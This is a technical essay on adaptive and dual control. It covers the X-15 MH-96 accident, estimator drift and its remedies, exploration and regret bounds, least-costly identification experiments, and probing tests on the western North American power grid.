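The X-15 that broke up in November 1967 had an adaptive control system, the MH-96, which had no plant estimates that could drift. The MH-96 kept its gain near the highest stable value, where it had a known tendency to oscillate. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call this the only aerospace flight accident to have killed a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

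*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) reconstructs the flight. One minute after launch, the motor of an experiment on the wingtip began to arc, disturbing the plane's electrical system for almost three minutes. Managers had not required tests of the equipment under flight conditions because they did not consider it critical. Warning lights came on and the plane's heading began to drift, while ground control kept telling the pilot, Michael Adams, that he was in good shape. Near the top of the climb he switched to manual control of the small rockets that steer the plane in thin air, and apparently forgot to switch off the MH-96. The plane went into a spin.

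The plane came out of the spin upside down, in a 45-degree dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to oscillate, driving the control surfaces back and forth between their limits at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. The plane broke up 17 seconds after the oscillation began. At that speed a surface takes more than two seconds to move from one limit to the other, so if the controller commands faster reversals, they happen late. As with the MIT rule, late corrections sustain the oscillation. The dive also took the plane quickly into thicker air, where a lower gain is needed.

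Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical fault set off the accident and that the loads from the oscillation destroyed the plane. They think switching off the MH-96 would probably have prevented the oscillation. NASA's short *X-15 Ship #3 Launched over Delamar Lake, NV* also attributes the oscillation to the adaptive system, and says the spin followed a drift in heading after the electrical disturbance. In both accounts, the adaptive system removed the pilot's chance of recovery but did not by itself cause the loss of control.

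Dydek and colleagues attribute more of the accident to the control system. They simulated the plane with a reconstructed MH-96 and assumed that the electrical fault reduced the effect of one of the combined pitch and roll surfaces by 80%. The simulated plane drifted by about 15 degrees, spun and oscillated, much as the real one had, but unlike the real one it never came out of the spin. A modern adaptive controller brought the simulated plane safely through the same fault, and they conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. That conclusion is too strong, because they chose the 80% figure to represent a fault that nobody measured, and their simulation leaves out the misleading instruments and overloaded pilot that Barshi and colleagues emphasize.

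### A model that holds for some controllers only

Adaptation can fail even with accurate data and no disturbance if the controller uses a model outside the conditions where the model is accurate. Suppose one plant has a single one-second lag, 1/(s+1), and another also has a 0.1-second lag, 1/((s+1)(0.1s+1)). If the input jumps by one unit, both outputs rise smoothly to one and never differ by more than 0.08. With a little measurement noise, an engineer could easily fit the first model to data from the second plant.

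When the loop is closed, the controller sets the input to a gain times the difference between the set-point and the output. At a gain of 1, the two plants behave much alike and neither overshoots. At a gain of 100, the first plant reaches its final value smoothly within a few hundredths of a second, while the second overshoots by 58% and rings at about five cycles per second. If the second plant also had a third lag of a hundredth of a second, which would be even harder to see in the original test, the loop would become unstable at a gain of about 122.

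Plants that behave very differently in open loop can also behave almost identically under feedback. The output of 1/s keeps climbing as long as the input is positive, so an open-loop test easily tells it apart from 1/(s+1). Under a feedback gain of 100, the two are almost indistinguishable, because the feedback acts long before the difference in their slow behaviour becomes noticeable.

A fitted model is reliable only for controllers similar to the one that was running when the data were collected. Anderson concludes that an adaptive algorithm's own changes to the controller may therefore introduce instability. Certainty equivalence makes the problem worse, because a model that fits well under a cautious controller often leads to a much more aggressive one.

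### Remedies and what they cost

In the example of the two lags, the engineer could raise the gain in steps and compare the plant with the model each time. At a gain of 10, the plant overshoots by 14%, but the one-lag model predicts no overshoot at any gain, so the engineer would discover the missing lag well before reaching a gain of 100. *Small controller changes* take time, because each step requires a new record long enough to refit the model. They also limit how quickly a controller can respond to a sudden fault, which may require a large change.

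Changing the controller slowly does not stop drift. Annaswamy and Fradkov divide the work that followed Rohrs's results into two families. One kept the old adaptation laws and relied on persistently exciting commands, and the other changed the laws to tolerate disturbances and unmodeled dynamics without such commands.

The simplest change is to *freeze adaptation* once the settings are good. The controller is then fixed, so ordinary stability analysis applies. But it no longer follows changes in the plant, so someone has to decide when to restart adaptation, and freezing during a drift preserves bad settings.

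A *dead zone* stops adaptation whenever the error is small enough for disturbances to explain it. To set the threshold, the designer has to know how large the disturbances can be. If the threshold is too low, drift returns, and if it is too high, the controller ignores errors it could have removed. In Tsakalis's simulation, a threshold of 0.6, slightly above the largest disturbance, made the bursts much smaller. But the error reached almost 2 when the command was 1, because the controller stopped learning before its settings were right. Tsakalis also proves that dead zones give no comparable protection if the plant changes. The true parameters can change without affecting the error while the signals are quiet, so the estimates are already wrong when the signals pick up again.

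*Projection* keeps the estimates inside a region that the designer believes contains the true values. This stops them from drifting without limit, but bursts can still be as large as the region allows. Tsakalis's region allowed feedback settings from −4 to 4, some of which destabilise the plant. A smaller region is safer but requires the designer to know more in advance. If a single controller could stabilise every plant in the region, adaptation would not be needed for stability.

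Tsakalis describes a way to shrink the region during operation by discarding parameter values that the data and a known limit on the disturbances rule out. In the simulation, this suppressed the later bursts and removed the steady error left by the dead zone. The first burst still happened because the early data ruled out few values. When he started the simulation with a period of large signals, this burst did not occur, but the final region was much larger because the burst had produced data that ruled out more values. The method also needs a limit on the disturbances that holds at every moment. If a single disturbance exceeds it, the data may rule out every remaining value, and the algorithm then has to start over.

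*Leakage*, also called σ-modification, pulls each estimate toward a prior guess, for example by shrinking it 1% at every step. This keeps a wrong estimate from growing without limit, and the designer does not need to know how large the disturbances can be. But leakage also biases the estimates. In Åström's estimator, with his adaptation speed of 0.1, a 1% leak toward zero leaves the estimate about 9% too low even with rich data and no disturbance.

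Leakage does not always prevent bursting and can even cause it. Suppose a is 1.5, the set-point is zero and the output has come to rest. With no new information, the leak lowers the estimate from 1.5 to 0.5 in about 110 steps. The multiplier a − â is then 1, the feedback is too weak, and the output starts to grow again. The growing output supplies new data, and the estimate recovers. With these numbers the swings gradually die down to a small constant error, but they never stop if the plant is more unstable (a = 3, for example) and the leak is slow. Leaking toward a guess that already stabilises the plant avoids the problem, if the designer has such a guess.

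The remaining option is to *add a probing signal* so that the data always determine the estimates. In Åström's example with a set-point of 1 and a push of 1.2, a least squares estimator would settle on a value that destabilises the loop. A sine wave can prevent this, but only if it makes the output swing permanently by almost half a unit to either side. The probe also has to stay at frequencies where the model is accurate, since a probe at 16.1 radians per second would have caused the same problem in Rohrs's controllers as the command did.

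## How much performance must be given up in order to learn?

A probing signal gives an adaptive controller the data it needs to keep its estimates accurate, but it also pushes the plant off its target. Feldbaum's *dual control* accounts for both effects, since every input steers the plant now and also determines how much the next output will reveal about it. The best controller therefore acts less than a certainty-equivalence controller when its estimates are uncertain (*caution*), but acts more when it needs to learn (*probing*).

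### Caution and probing

One step of arithmetic explains caution. Take the unstable aircraft with a = 1.2, and suppose the controller knows a but is unsure of the elevator's strength b. Its belief about b has mean m and variance v. If the noise has variance σ², the expected square of the next error is

(1.2·y + m·u)² + v·u² + σ²

The middle term grows with the input because a large movement of an elevator of unknown strength has a very uncertain effect. The input that minimises the whole expression is u = −k·y with k = 1.2·m/(m² + v). Certainty equivalence sets v to zero and uses k = 1.2/m. For an estimate of 0.1 this gain is 12, which destabilises the aircraft if the elevator's true strength is 0.5. The cautious gain, which accounts for the estimate's standard deviation of 0.5, is 0.46. The multiplier is then 0.97, so the error shrinks, though slowly.

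The controller learns little from small inputs, however. After each step, Bayes' rule changes the variance v to v/(1 + v·u²/σ²). With noise of one degree and a pitch error of one degree, the cautious input reduces v by about 5%, while an input of two degrees would halve it. A controller that is only cautious can stay uncertain for a long time, because its uncertainty keeps its inputs small and small inputs reduce the uncertainty slowly.

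The extreme case is an elevator that may be wired backwards, so that b is 0.5 or −0.5 with equal chances. Then m is zero and so is the cautious gain. The controller never moves the elevator, so it learns nothing about the wiring, and gusts of one degree raise the expected squared error from zero to about 85 in ten steps. A single elevator movement of four degrees would push the nose two degrees one way or the other. This would add 4 to the expected squared error at the next step and let the controller identify the wiring correctly about 98 times in 100. A controller that looks only one step ahead never makes this movement.

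### Why the exact solution is usually out of reach

Looking further ahead requires the *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of a state as the cost of the next step plus the value of the state that follows, assuming the best input each time. To apply it to dual control, we count the controller's beliefs as part of the state. For the aircraft with uncertain wiring, the state is the pitch error y and the probability p that the wiring is correct:

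V(y, p) = min over u of E[ y′² + λ·V(y′, p′) ]

Here y′ and p′ are the next values of y and p, and λ, just below one, discounts later costs. The input u affects the right-hand side through both y′ and p′. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the wiring is correct by exp(u·(y′ − 1.2·y)/σ²), which equals 1 if u is zero. So the controller learns about the wiring only by moving the elevator, and the equation includes the value of that learning through p′.

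A computer can solve this equation on a grid when there are only two arguments. If a and b are both unknown and the beliefs are Gaussian, the state consists of y, two means, two variances and a covariance. A grid with 100 values for each of these six numbers has a trillion points, and at each one the computer has to search over inputs and average over possible outputs. With ten unknown parameters, the beliefs alone take up 65 numbers. The search over inputs is also awkward because there can be two best inputs. When the aircraft is on target and the wiring is equally likely to be right or wrong, moving the elevator up is as good as moving it down, so if a probe is worth making, the best inputs lie on either side of zero, and zero is worse than both.

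Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, describe the slow progress of exact theory even for a plant with no dynamics, whose output depends only on the current input. Prescott studied this problem in 1972, since economists face it whenever a policymaker is unsure of a policy's effect. Kiefer and Nyarko later proved that an optimal policy exists over an unlimited horizon, but only for bounded inputs and costs. Wang and colleagues extend this result to unbounded inputs and quadratic costs. Their proof relies on the expected value of m² + v staying constant whatever the input. If a probe will halve v, the expected value of m² must therefore rise by as much as v falls, though the controller cannot predict which way m will move. The paper also proves that standard iterative methods converge to the solution. But it replaces the Gaussian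 noise with a discrete substitute, and leaves open how far the resulting policy is from the best one for the original problem.

Most working designs use approximations. *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (2024) calls its controllers *implicit* dual controllers, an earlier survey's term for suboptimal solutions to a dual control problem.

### The square-root law

*Regret* is the total extra cost of a learning controller compared with the best controller for a plant that is known from the start. We can work out how regret grows with time even without finding the optimal controller.

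Take the stable aircraft with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, noise of one degree, and a cost at each step of y² + u². The best gain is about 0.62, and the average cost under it is 2.12 per step. A learning controller pays extra in two ways:

- A random probe of variance s² costs q·s² per step. For this aircraft q is 1.53, made up of 1 for moving the elevator and 0.53 for the pitch errors that follow.
- Ignorance of b makes the gain wrong. Near the best gain, the extra cost is proportional to the square of the gain's error, and so to the variance of the estimate of b. That variance is inversely proportional to the information gathered, which is the sum I of all the probe variances so far. The extra cost is therefore c/I per step, and for this aircraft c is 1.56.

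A constant probe makes the second cost fade but pays the first forever, so regret grows in proportion to time. Suppose instead that the variance of the probe shrinks as r/√t. The information after t steps is then about 2r·√t, and the two costs at step t add up to

(q·r + c/(2r))/√t

The sum of 1/√t over T steps is about 2√T. The total is smallest when r = √(c/(2q)). For this aircraft, that is r = 0.71, which gives a total of about 4.4·√T.

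No other schedule can improve on this growth rate. If the probes over the whole period add up to E, the information never exceeds E, so the loss from ignorance is at least c/E at each of the T steps. Adding the loss from probing, q·E, gives a total loss of at least q·E + c·T/E, which is never less than 2·√(q·c·T), or about 3.1·√T.

| Probing | Regret after 100 steps | Regret after 10,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
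| Constant variance of 0.5 | 93 | 7,700 |
| Variance shrinking as 0.71/√t | 44 | 440 |
| Lower limit for any schedule | 31 | 310 |

With the shrinking probe, learning adds about 21% to the cost of the first 100 steps and 2% to the cost of the first 10,000. The typical size of the probe falls from 0.27 degrees at step 100 to 0.08 degrees at step 10,000. The figures for 100 steps are rough because the standard error of b is still about 0.26 by then, half the value of b. A better-designed probing signal can lower the constants in the added cost, but not its growth rate.

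Sometimes it is best not to probe at all. Suppose earlier tests have measured b with a standard error of 0.25. The remaining uncertainty about b then causes a performance loss of about 0.1 per step, or 10 over 100 steps, which is far less than the totals above. Adding a small probe improves total performance only if the aircraft will fly for more than about 250 further steps. *Sharp Critical Minimax Laws and No-Learning Thresholds in Continuous-Time Adaptive Control* (2026) derives an exact boundary of this kind for a continuous-time problem with a fixed end time.

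### The matching lower bound

The argument above assumes random probing around a fixed gain. A cleverer method might conceivably escape the law, and some researchers had conjectured that regret could grow only logarithmically, as it does in many simpler learning problems with bowl-shaped costs. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, proved otherwise for the *linear-quadratic regulator*, the problem of controlling a linear plant at the lowest quadratic cost. For a plant with n state variables and m inputs, the best achievable regret grows as

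√(m²·n·T)

up to logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of inputs doubles the regret, while doubling the number of state variables raises it by about 40%.

The lower bound holds because data gathered under the best feedback gain for one plant also fit other plants with different best gains. A controller that does well on all of them must depart from that gain often enough to distinguish them, and each departure worsens performance. The proof needs only plants whose distance from the original shrinks as T^(−1/4), so rough advance knowledge of the plant does not help for long.

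Their upper bound comes from a simple algorithm that applies certainty equivalence, adds random noise with variance shrinking as 1/√t, and refits the model at intervals that double in length. Such undirected noise explores very inefficiently in many other learning problems, but it works here because the plant's own noise already makes it possible to estimate everything except the directions that can't be identified under feedback.

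The theorem assumes that the plant is linear and constant, that the controller measures the full state, that independent Gaussian noise reaches every state variable, and that moving the input carries a penalty. The algorithm must also start with a controller that stabilises the plant. The lower bound also requires that the best closed loop not cancel every error in one step. The theorem is much more precise about how fast the lost performance grows than about how large it is. For the aircraft above, the plant-dependent factor in the upper bound is nearly 2,000 times the one in the lower bound.

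### When ordinary operation is informative enough

Suppose the pilot's commands already move the elevator with a variance of 0.5, unrelated to the gusts. The best controller would carry out these commands too, so they add nothing to the regret. Information about the dynamics then grows in proportion to time, so the remaining uncertainty adds c/(0.5·t) to the regret at step t, and total regret over T steps grows as the logarithm of T. For the aircraft, it is about 16 after 100 steps and 30 after 10,000.

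Prior knowledge can have the same effect. If the designer knows b, they can estimate a from data recorded under any fixed gain. Earlier papers proved that regret then grows only as a power of log T.

Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*, show that even this much information is not always necessary. Their condition, *controller identifiability*, requires that any small change in the parameters that leaves the data under the best controller unchanged also leaves unchanged the performance of the controller computed from the changed parameters. The aircraft satisfies this condition under minimum variance control, where only the ratio a/b matters, but not with an elevator penalty.

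When the condition holds, they prove that expected regret grows no faster than log²T. Between 100 and 10,000 steps, log²T quadruples, while √T increases tenfold. Their algorithm probes for a short initial period, whose length grows as log T, and then applies certainty equivalence without probing.

In general, the designer cannot check controller identifiability before learning the plant. But for minimum variance control with several state variables, knowing the directions in which the inputs push the state is enough, even without knowing how strongly they push. Vignola and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated cart that balances a pole, where the pole's length determines the direction. Over 700,000 steps, regret was consistent with the theorem for a learner that knew the direction and grew visibly faster for one that did not.

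Dropping the input penalty does not by itself guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T. In one family of plants, the best controller uses smaller and smaller inputs as a parameter θ approaches zero, so the data contain less and less information about θ. The worst regret over this family grows at least as fast as √T even without the penalty. The proven constant is tiny, and the bound is negative until T exceeds about 44 million steps, so the result establishes the growth rate but does not show how much performance is lost in practice.

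### Randomising only until the data suffice

All these results average over random noise. *Minimax* dual control instead assumes the worst disturbances and the worst parameters within given limits, which makes the Bellman equation solvable for a few classes of plant. Rantzer (2025), in *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems*, solves it exactly for plants in which every state variable has its own input, of known strength but unknown sign. The state matrix A is also unknown, except that it multiplies the length of the state vector by a known factor α. If α exceeds 1, no fixed linear controller can stabilise all of these plants.

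The solution compares the evidence for the best-fitting plant with the square of the error that would result if the controller did nothing. If the evidence is at least twice that square, the controller uses certainty equivalence with no randomness. Otherwise it randomises. For a plant with one variable, it can do this by tossing a weighted coin to choose between pushing up and pushing down, always with the same force as certainty equivalence would use. The coin starts out fair and becomes more biased as the evidence grows.

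The theorem also gives an exact price for ignorance. A controller that knew the signs could cancel each error in one step, so the total squared error would equal that of the disturbances. Without that knowledge, the worst-case ratio between the two is

(α + √(1 + α²))²

which is 7.6 when α is 1.2, and no controller can do better. In simulations with 10 and 100 state variables, the controller brought the plant to its target after almost exactly as many steps as there were variables, and its estimates then improved more slowly because the remaining errors carried less information. These results assume full measurements and no input penalty. Rantzer (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Adaptive Control for Systems on Cones*, obtains exact solutions for some other plants by extending a theory of optimal control on positive cones.

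*Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) allows an input penalty and a range of strengths and directions for the input, but only for a plant with one input and with A known. It solves a Bellman inequality, which guarantees an upper bound on the total cost but does not show that this bound is the lowest any controller could achieve. In the paper's one simulation, an unstable plant starts close to a state from which it would return to rest by itself. The controller does nothing for three steps because probing is not yet worthwhile, randomises for one step as the error starts to grow, and then acts deterministically. Estimating A and B together is still an open problem in this framework.

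Another way to direct exploration is to change the cost the controller minimises. Bartos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards*, subtract a bonus from the cost of moving the state and input in directions that past data have explored poorly. If the bonus halved the aircraft's elevator penalty, for example, the best gain would rise from 0.62 to 0.84. Because the gain changes, the controller can learn without added noise. The bonus shrinks as data accumulate, and the regret again grows as √T up to logarithmic factors.

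Bartos and colleagues tested the method on simulated aircraft pitch and drone control, with 40 noise sequences of 200 steps each. It had the lowest median regret of the five methods, though all five were similar. The two methods that solve harder optimisation problems took about ten times as long to update the controller each time. The theoretical size of the bonus depends on quantities that a designer does not know, so they tuned it by cross-validation. A controller learning on a single real plant could not do this.

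### What regret bounds leave out

Regret is a sum, so many small errors can add up to the same regret as one large error. The aircraft's regret of 440 over 10,000 steps could come from an average excess of 0.044 at every step, or almost entirely from one swing of 20 degrees. If the aircraft breaks up beyond 15 degrees, only the swing would destroy it. The X-15's fatal oscillation lasted 17 seconds and would have had little effect on an average over a long flight.

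Rare failures also complicate the proofs. Vignola and colleagues point out that a bad estimate can destabilise the plant at enormous cost, so expected regret can be large even if almost every run goes well. Their algorithm returns permanently to a safe initial controller if the state or the gain becomes too large, or if the estimated model yields no valid controller. Since a permanent return adds a cost proportional to T, they make the chance of failure smaller than 1/T². Many other theorems, including that of Bartos and colleagues, hold only with high probability and do not bound the cost of the remaining runs.

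Random variation between runs can also be as large as the extra cost due to learning. For the aircraft, gusts alone give the total cost over 10,000 steps a standard deviation of about 430, even when the controller uses the best gain from the start. A designer therefore cannot tell from a single run whether a high cost came from inefficient learning or bad luck.

The bounds also assume a safe starting controller. For an unstable plant, knowing such a controller can provide most of the information the designer needs, and finding one may be the most dangerous part of learning. The bounds usually don't limit the state or the input at any particular moment either.

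Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026) build such limits into the controller in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*. At each planning step, their method generates candidate manoeuvres that would be informative, each paired with a backup plan that does not explore. It discards any pair that could violate the safety limits, then any that would push the total predicted cost above a fixed limit. It picks the remaining manoeuvre that should reduce uncertainty the most, or continues with the last safe plan if none remain. They demonstrate the method on a quadrotor with unknown drag and a racing car with unknown tyre grip. The guarantee for the quadrotor requires a known range for each parameter and a known limit on the disturbances. The racing car has no ready-made backup plan, so the method checks its manoeuvres on random samples of grip and disturbance, and the guarantee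 holds only with a chosen probability.

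## How can a system be tested cheaply while it stays in service?

Engineers often want to replace the controller on a plant that already works. They can test the plant while it runs, fit a model to the data and design a better controller from the model. Huang, Hjalmarsson and Gerencsér (2013), in *Adaptive input design for LTI systems*, write that experiments make up most of the cost of modelling a plant from data, because a longer test takes more staff time, energy and material and loses more production.

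### Buying just enough accuracy

The older approach to designing a test limits the power of the probing signal and looks for the signal that gives the most accurate model. Bombois, Scorletti and colleagues (2006) reversed the problem in *Least costly identification experiment for control*. They fixed the performance the new controller must achieve and looked for the least disruptive test that guarantees it, because any further accuracy in the model is unnecessary.

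In their method, the old controller keeps running and the engineers add a probing signal to its output. After N measurements they have a model and an *uncertainty region*, a set of plants that contains the real one with a chosen probability such as 95%. The new controller will perform well enough on the model and on some range of plants around it. The test is good enough if the whole uncertainty region lies inside that range. Its cost is

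J = α₁·(power the probe adds to the output) + α₂·(power it adds to the input)

where power means average squared size, and the engineers choose the weights α₁ and α₂.

The size of the uncertainty region depends on the covariance matrix P of the parameter estimates. For long records,

P⁻¹ = N·[ (1/σ²)·(1/2π)·∫ F(ω)·F(ω)*·Φ(ω) dω + V ], with the integral running from −π to π

A larger P⁻¹ means less uncertainty. σ² is the noise variance, and Φ(ω) is the probe's power at frequency ω. F(ω) has one entry per parameter, which measures how much a small change in that parameter would alter the response at ω, relative to the noise at ω. The asterisk marks the conjugate transpose, so the product is a matrix. V is the information that ordinary disturbances provide without any probe.

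Everything in the brackets is multiplied by N, so a test twice as long needs at most half the probing power. If V alone determines all the parameters, a long enough record needs no probe, which Bombois and colleagues call costless identification. This requires a sufficiently complex controller and exact knowledge of the model's order. The aircraft whose controller uses a reading one step old qualifies, but the one with u(t) = −y(t) does not.

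### Where to put the power

How much a probe disturbs the plant depends on its frequency. With a = 0.9, b = 0.5 and k = 1, gusts already reveal a − b, so the probe only has to measure b, and a weak probe does this about equally well at any frequency. But each unit of probing power adds about 0.69 units to the power of the pitch error if the probe changes slowly, 0.30 if it is *white noise*, which has equal power at all frequencies, and 0.13 if it flips sign at every step. If only pitch matters, the probe that flips sign therefore disturbs the plant least. If elevator movement counts equally, the totals are 0.72, 1.60 and 1.97, in the same order, and the slow probe causes the least disturbance.

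Model errors also harm the new controller more at some frequencies than at others. The plant from the previous examples, with lags of 1 and 0.1 seconds, rings at about five cycles per second under a gain of 100. At that frequency the loop amplifies disturbances about three times, and if the model is 10% off, the real loop could amplify them more than four times. Feedback reduces slow disturbances by a factor of 91 to 111 even if the model is 10% off, so measuring the slow response more precisely would help little. The most efficient test puts its power at the frequencies where errors matter most for control, unless probing there disturbs the plant too much.

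Hjalmarsson (2009), in *System Identification of Complex and Structured Systems*, calls this letting sleeping dogs lie: the test should excite what matters for control and leave the rest alone. For models in which the noise simply adds to the output, he gives a formula that shows the trade-off:

(1/2π)·∫ N·Φ(ω)·Var[Ĝ(ω)] dω = n·σ²

Here Ĝ(ω) is the estimated response at frequency ω and n is the number of parameters. Because the total is fixed, when energy is limited, greater accuracy at some frequencies means less at others. In one of his examples, the new controller met its specification in 93% of cases after a test designed for it, compared with 60% after a white-noise test.

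Bombois and colleagues tried their method on a simulated mechanical transmission with six unknown parameters. Without a probing signal, the test would need 4,901 measurements. For tests of 500 to 4,500 measurements, the best probing signal disturbed the system between a third and a half as much as white noise that met the same requirement. These results depend on the model having the right structure and the records being long enough for the large-sample formula to hold.

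### Designing a test for a plant nobody knows yet

The formula for P⁻¹ contains the true parameters, because F(ω) depends on how the real plant responds. An engineer therefore needs to know the plant to design the best test for learning it, which Hjalmarsson calls a "major obstacle". Bombois and colleagues planned their test using estimates from an earlier one of 500 measurements, which was too short to meet the performance requirement but good enough for planning. In case these estimates were poor, they drew 46 plausible plants from the earlier test's uncertainty region and used the longest test length that any of them required. This lengthened the costless test by about 20%, from 4,901 to 5,897 measurements.

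Another option is to test in stages, redesigning the probe as the estimates improve. Huang and colleagues proved that for a stable linear plant with one input and one output, this eventually matches the accuracy of a test designed with perfect knowledge of the plant. The theorem applies to very long records, however, and does not specify how long is enough. In the simulations of *Active Learning for Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2020), a staged test with sine waves did much better than random noise and nearly as well as a test designed with the true parameters.

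Staged tests can also aim to improve control performance instead of the model's general accuracy. In a simulated nonlinear example from *Active Learning for Control-Oriented Identification of Nonlinear Systems* (2024), some of the unknown parameters affect the plant only when its state is in certain regions. A general-purpose test sent the state to all of these regions, while the control-oriented test concentrated on the parameters that mattered for the task. The controller based on the control-oriented test performed better at every stage.

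The alternative to staging is to design for the worst case. *Robust targeted exploration for systems with non-stochastic disturbances* (Venkatasubramanian, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) starts from a set of possible plants and computes the weakest combination of sine waves that guarantees the required accuracy for all of them. It assumes only that the disturbances have limited total energy, not that they are random, so averaging is less useful. Suppose the aircraft's probe is half a degree up or down, and a gust of a tenth of a degree always pushes in the same direction as the probe. The estimate of b will be 0.2 too high however long the test lasts, and only a stronger probe reduces the error. Worst-case designs like this are safer when disturbances include effects that the model leaves out, but they require more power.

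A carefully designed test is not always better than random probing. In *High Effort, Low Gain*, Chatzikiriakos, Jamieson and Iannelli (2025) study how to pick the true plant from a finite list of candidates, and compare random probing with an ideal test designed by someone who already knows the answer. In one example with a single input, the two perform equally well. They then add d more inputs that drive only parts of the plant that are already known. Random noise spreads its power over all the inputs, so only 1/(d + 1) of that power is useful. With nine extra inputs, a designed test gives ten times as much information from the probe for the same power. Careful design helps most when much of the plant doesn't matter or is already known.

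### Probing the western North American power grid

The Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC) oversees the reliability of the grid that connects western Canada and the western United States. Its *Modes of Inter-Area Power Oscillations in the Western Interconnection* (2021) analyses planning cases in which the grid carries between about 94 and 180 gigawatts, depending on season and time of day. Generators in distant regions swing against each other through the transmission lines, like weights joined by springs. Each pattern of swinging, or *mode*, has its own frequency, between about 0.2 and 0.9 cycles per second. A mode's *damping* determines how quickly it dies out. With 5% damping, each swing is about 27% smaller than the one before, and with no damping the swings never shrink. In August 1996 one such oscillation grew until the grid split into islands. Operators therefore want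 to know the damping before it becomes dangerously low.

One way to measure how well a power grid damps oscillations is to disturb it briefly and record how the swings fade. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that operates much of the transmission network in the Northwest, does this with a braking resistor at Chief Joseph in Washington State. The resistor draws 1,400 MW for half a second, about 1.5% of the grid's load on a lightly loaded spring day, but uses less than 200 kilowatt-hours.

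The other way is to vary the power on the Pacific DC Intertie, a direct-current line between Oregon and southern California, by about 20 MW up and down, which is about 0.02% of the same load. The pattern looks random, but the engineers know it exactly. *Use of the WECC WAMS in Wide Area Probing Tests*, which covers three major tests in 2005 and 2006, reports that this probing roughly doubled the grid's natural background noise. It concludes that the probing provided sharp information with negligible interference and was an effective alternative to the brake.

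*Probing Signal Design for Power System Identification* (Pierre, Zhou and colleagues, 2010) explains how such a small signal can be enough. The signal combines many sine waves, with its power concentrated at the frequencies of the modes. The pattern lasts more than two minutes and repeats up to 15 times. Averaging 15 repetitions leaves the grid's response to the probe unchanged but reduces the power of the noise to a fifteenth. *WECC Dynamic Probing Tests* (Trudnowski, Pierre and colleagues, 2008) reports that estimates from the grid's ordinary fluctuations were often not accurate enough, and that estimates made during probing were much better. Probing replaces a half-second shock with 20 to 40 minutes of small movements, and the longer test makes up for the smaller signal, as in the formula for P⁻¹.

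### When to start and when to stop

Bonneville tested the grid in this way every year from 1999 to 2024. The Bonneville Power Administration's *PDCI Probing and Chief Joseph Brake Test Plan* (2025) schedules one test in June, when rivers are high and hydroelectric dams supply much of the power, and another in September, when thermal plants supply most of it. The test may start only under these conditions:

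- The grid is operating normally and within its limits, and the regional reliability coordinator agrees.
- The oscillation detection system shows no oscillations.
- Damping is above 9% for the slower of the grid's two north-south modes if Alberta is connected to the grid. If it is not, the slower mode disappears, and damping has to be above 5% for the faster one.
- Certain transformers and voltage-control equipment are in service, and the direct-current line carries more than 1,000 MW.

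The damping rule requires a rough value for the quantity the test is meant to measure. Operators can first estimate it from ordinary fluctuations, then use that estimate to check whether it is safe to run the test for a more precise one.

Operators first check the equipment with small changes, raising the line's power by 20 MW for ten seconds and then lowering it by 20 MW for ten seconds. Next they run one 100-second period of the noise signal and short sine waves at four frequencies, measure the natural noise, and then probe for 20 minutes. They use the brake once, at the end.

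If a disturbance occurs during probing, the operators stop immediately. The test director also suspends the sequence if there is an emergency anywhere on the western grid, if oscillations become too large, if a disturbance has just pushed the frequency below 59.90 cycles per second (normally 60), or if the test conflicts with a peak in the operators' workload. The plan allows a new attempt in the hour after conditions return to normal and sets an alternate date for each test.

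### What keeps the grid's tests cheap

Engineers know from the physics that the grid swings in a few modes, and roughly at which frequencies, so they can concentrate the probe there and estimate a few numbers. They still need to repeat the tests because the modes change. Trudnowski (2026), in *Thirty Years after 1996*, shows that the most widespread mode slows from 0.38 to 0.34 cycles per second when Alberta disconnects. He also links the better damping of the past decade to solar power in southern California, which changed the flows on the line from Oregon.

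With dense sensors, engineers can detect a small probe far from where it enters the grid. In 1978 engineers began varying the power on the same direct-current line to damp one oscillation, but they eventually switched the control off because it was destabilising another. Trudnowski attributes this to the lack of wide-area measurements. In 1996 the grid still had no synchronised measurements over a wide area, so nobody could determine which regions were swinging against each other. Synchronised sensors are now common, but coverage is uneven, and in 2021 WECC still rated two modes in British Columbia as "not understood" and asked for more sensors there.

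The grid also recovers quickly. A swing at 0.35 cycles per second with 5% damping falls to less than 4% of its original size within half a minute, so operators soon find out whether a probe caused trouble, and its effects do not accumulate. Although many companies own parts of the grid, one organisation is responsible for the test, and a named director can stop it. The same stopping rules would offer little protection if the probe's effects took years to appear, or if all those companies had to agree to stop it.

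Generators do not behave differently because someone is testing them, so Bonneville can post the test dates on its website and message other operators the day before without affecting the result. This may become less true as the equipment changes. Trudnowski points out that power sources connected through electronic inverters, such as solar farms, lack the inertia of spinning generators, and that large concentrated loads will need their own monitoring and protection schemes. The response of such equipment depends partly on software, which its owners can change between tests.

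## What happens when a system changes faster than it can be learned?

The regret bounds and test designs above mostly assume that the plant stays the same while the controller learns it. If the parameters change, old data no longer describe the plant, and an estimator that weights all its data equally responds more slowly as data accumulate. If it has averaged 1,000 measurements of a parameter when the parameter jumps to a new value, it needs another 1,000 to move its estimate halfway to that value. For this reason, Bartos, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Certainty-Equivalent Adaptive LQR for Linear Systems with Unknown Time-Varying Parameters*, call ordinary recursive least squares unsuitable for parameters that change continuously.

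### How much to forget

The simplest remedy is a *sliding window*, which uses only the last N measurements. Suppose the parameter moves at each step by a random amount with variance q, and each measurement has noise of variance r. The average of the last N measurements then has an expected squared error of about

r/N + q·N/3

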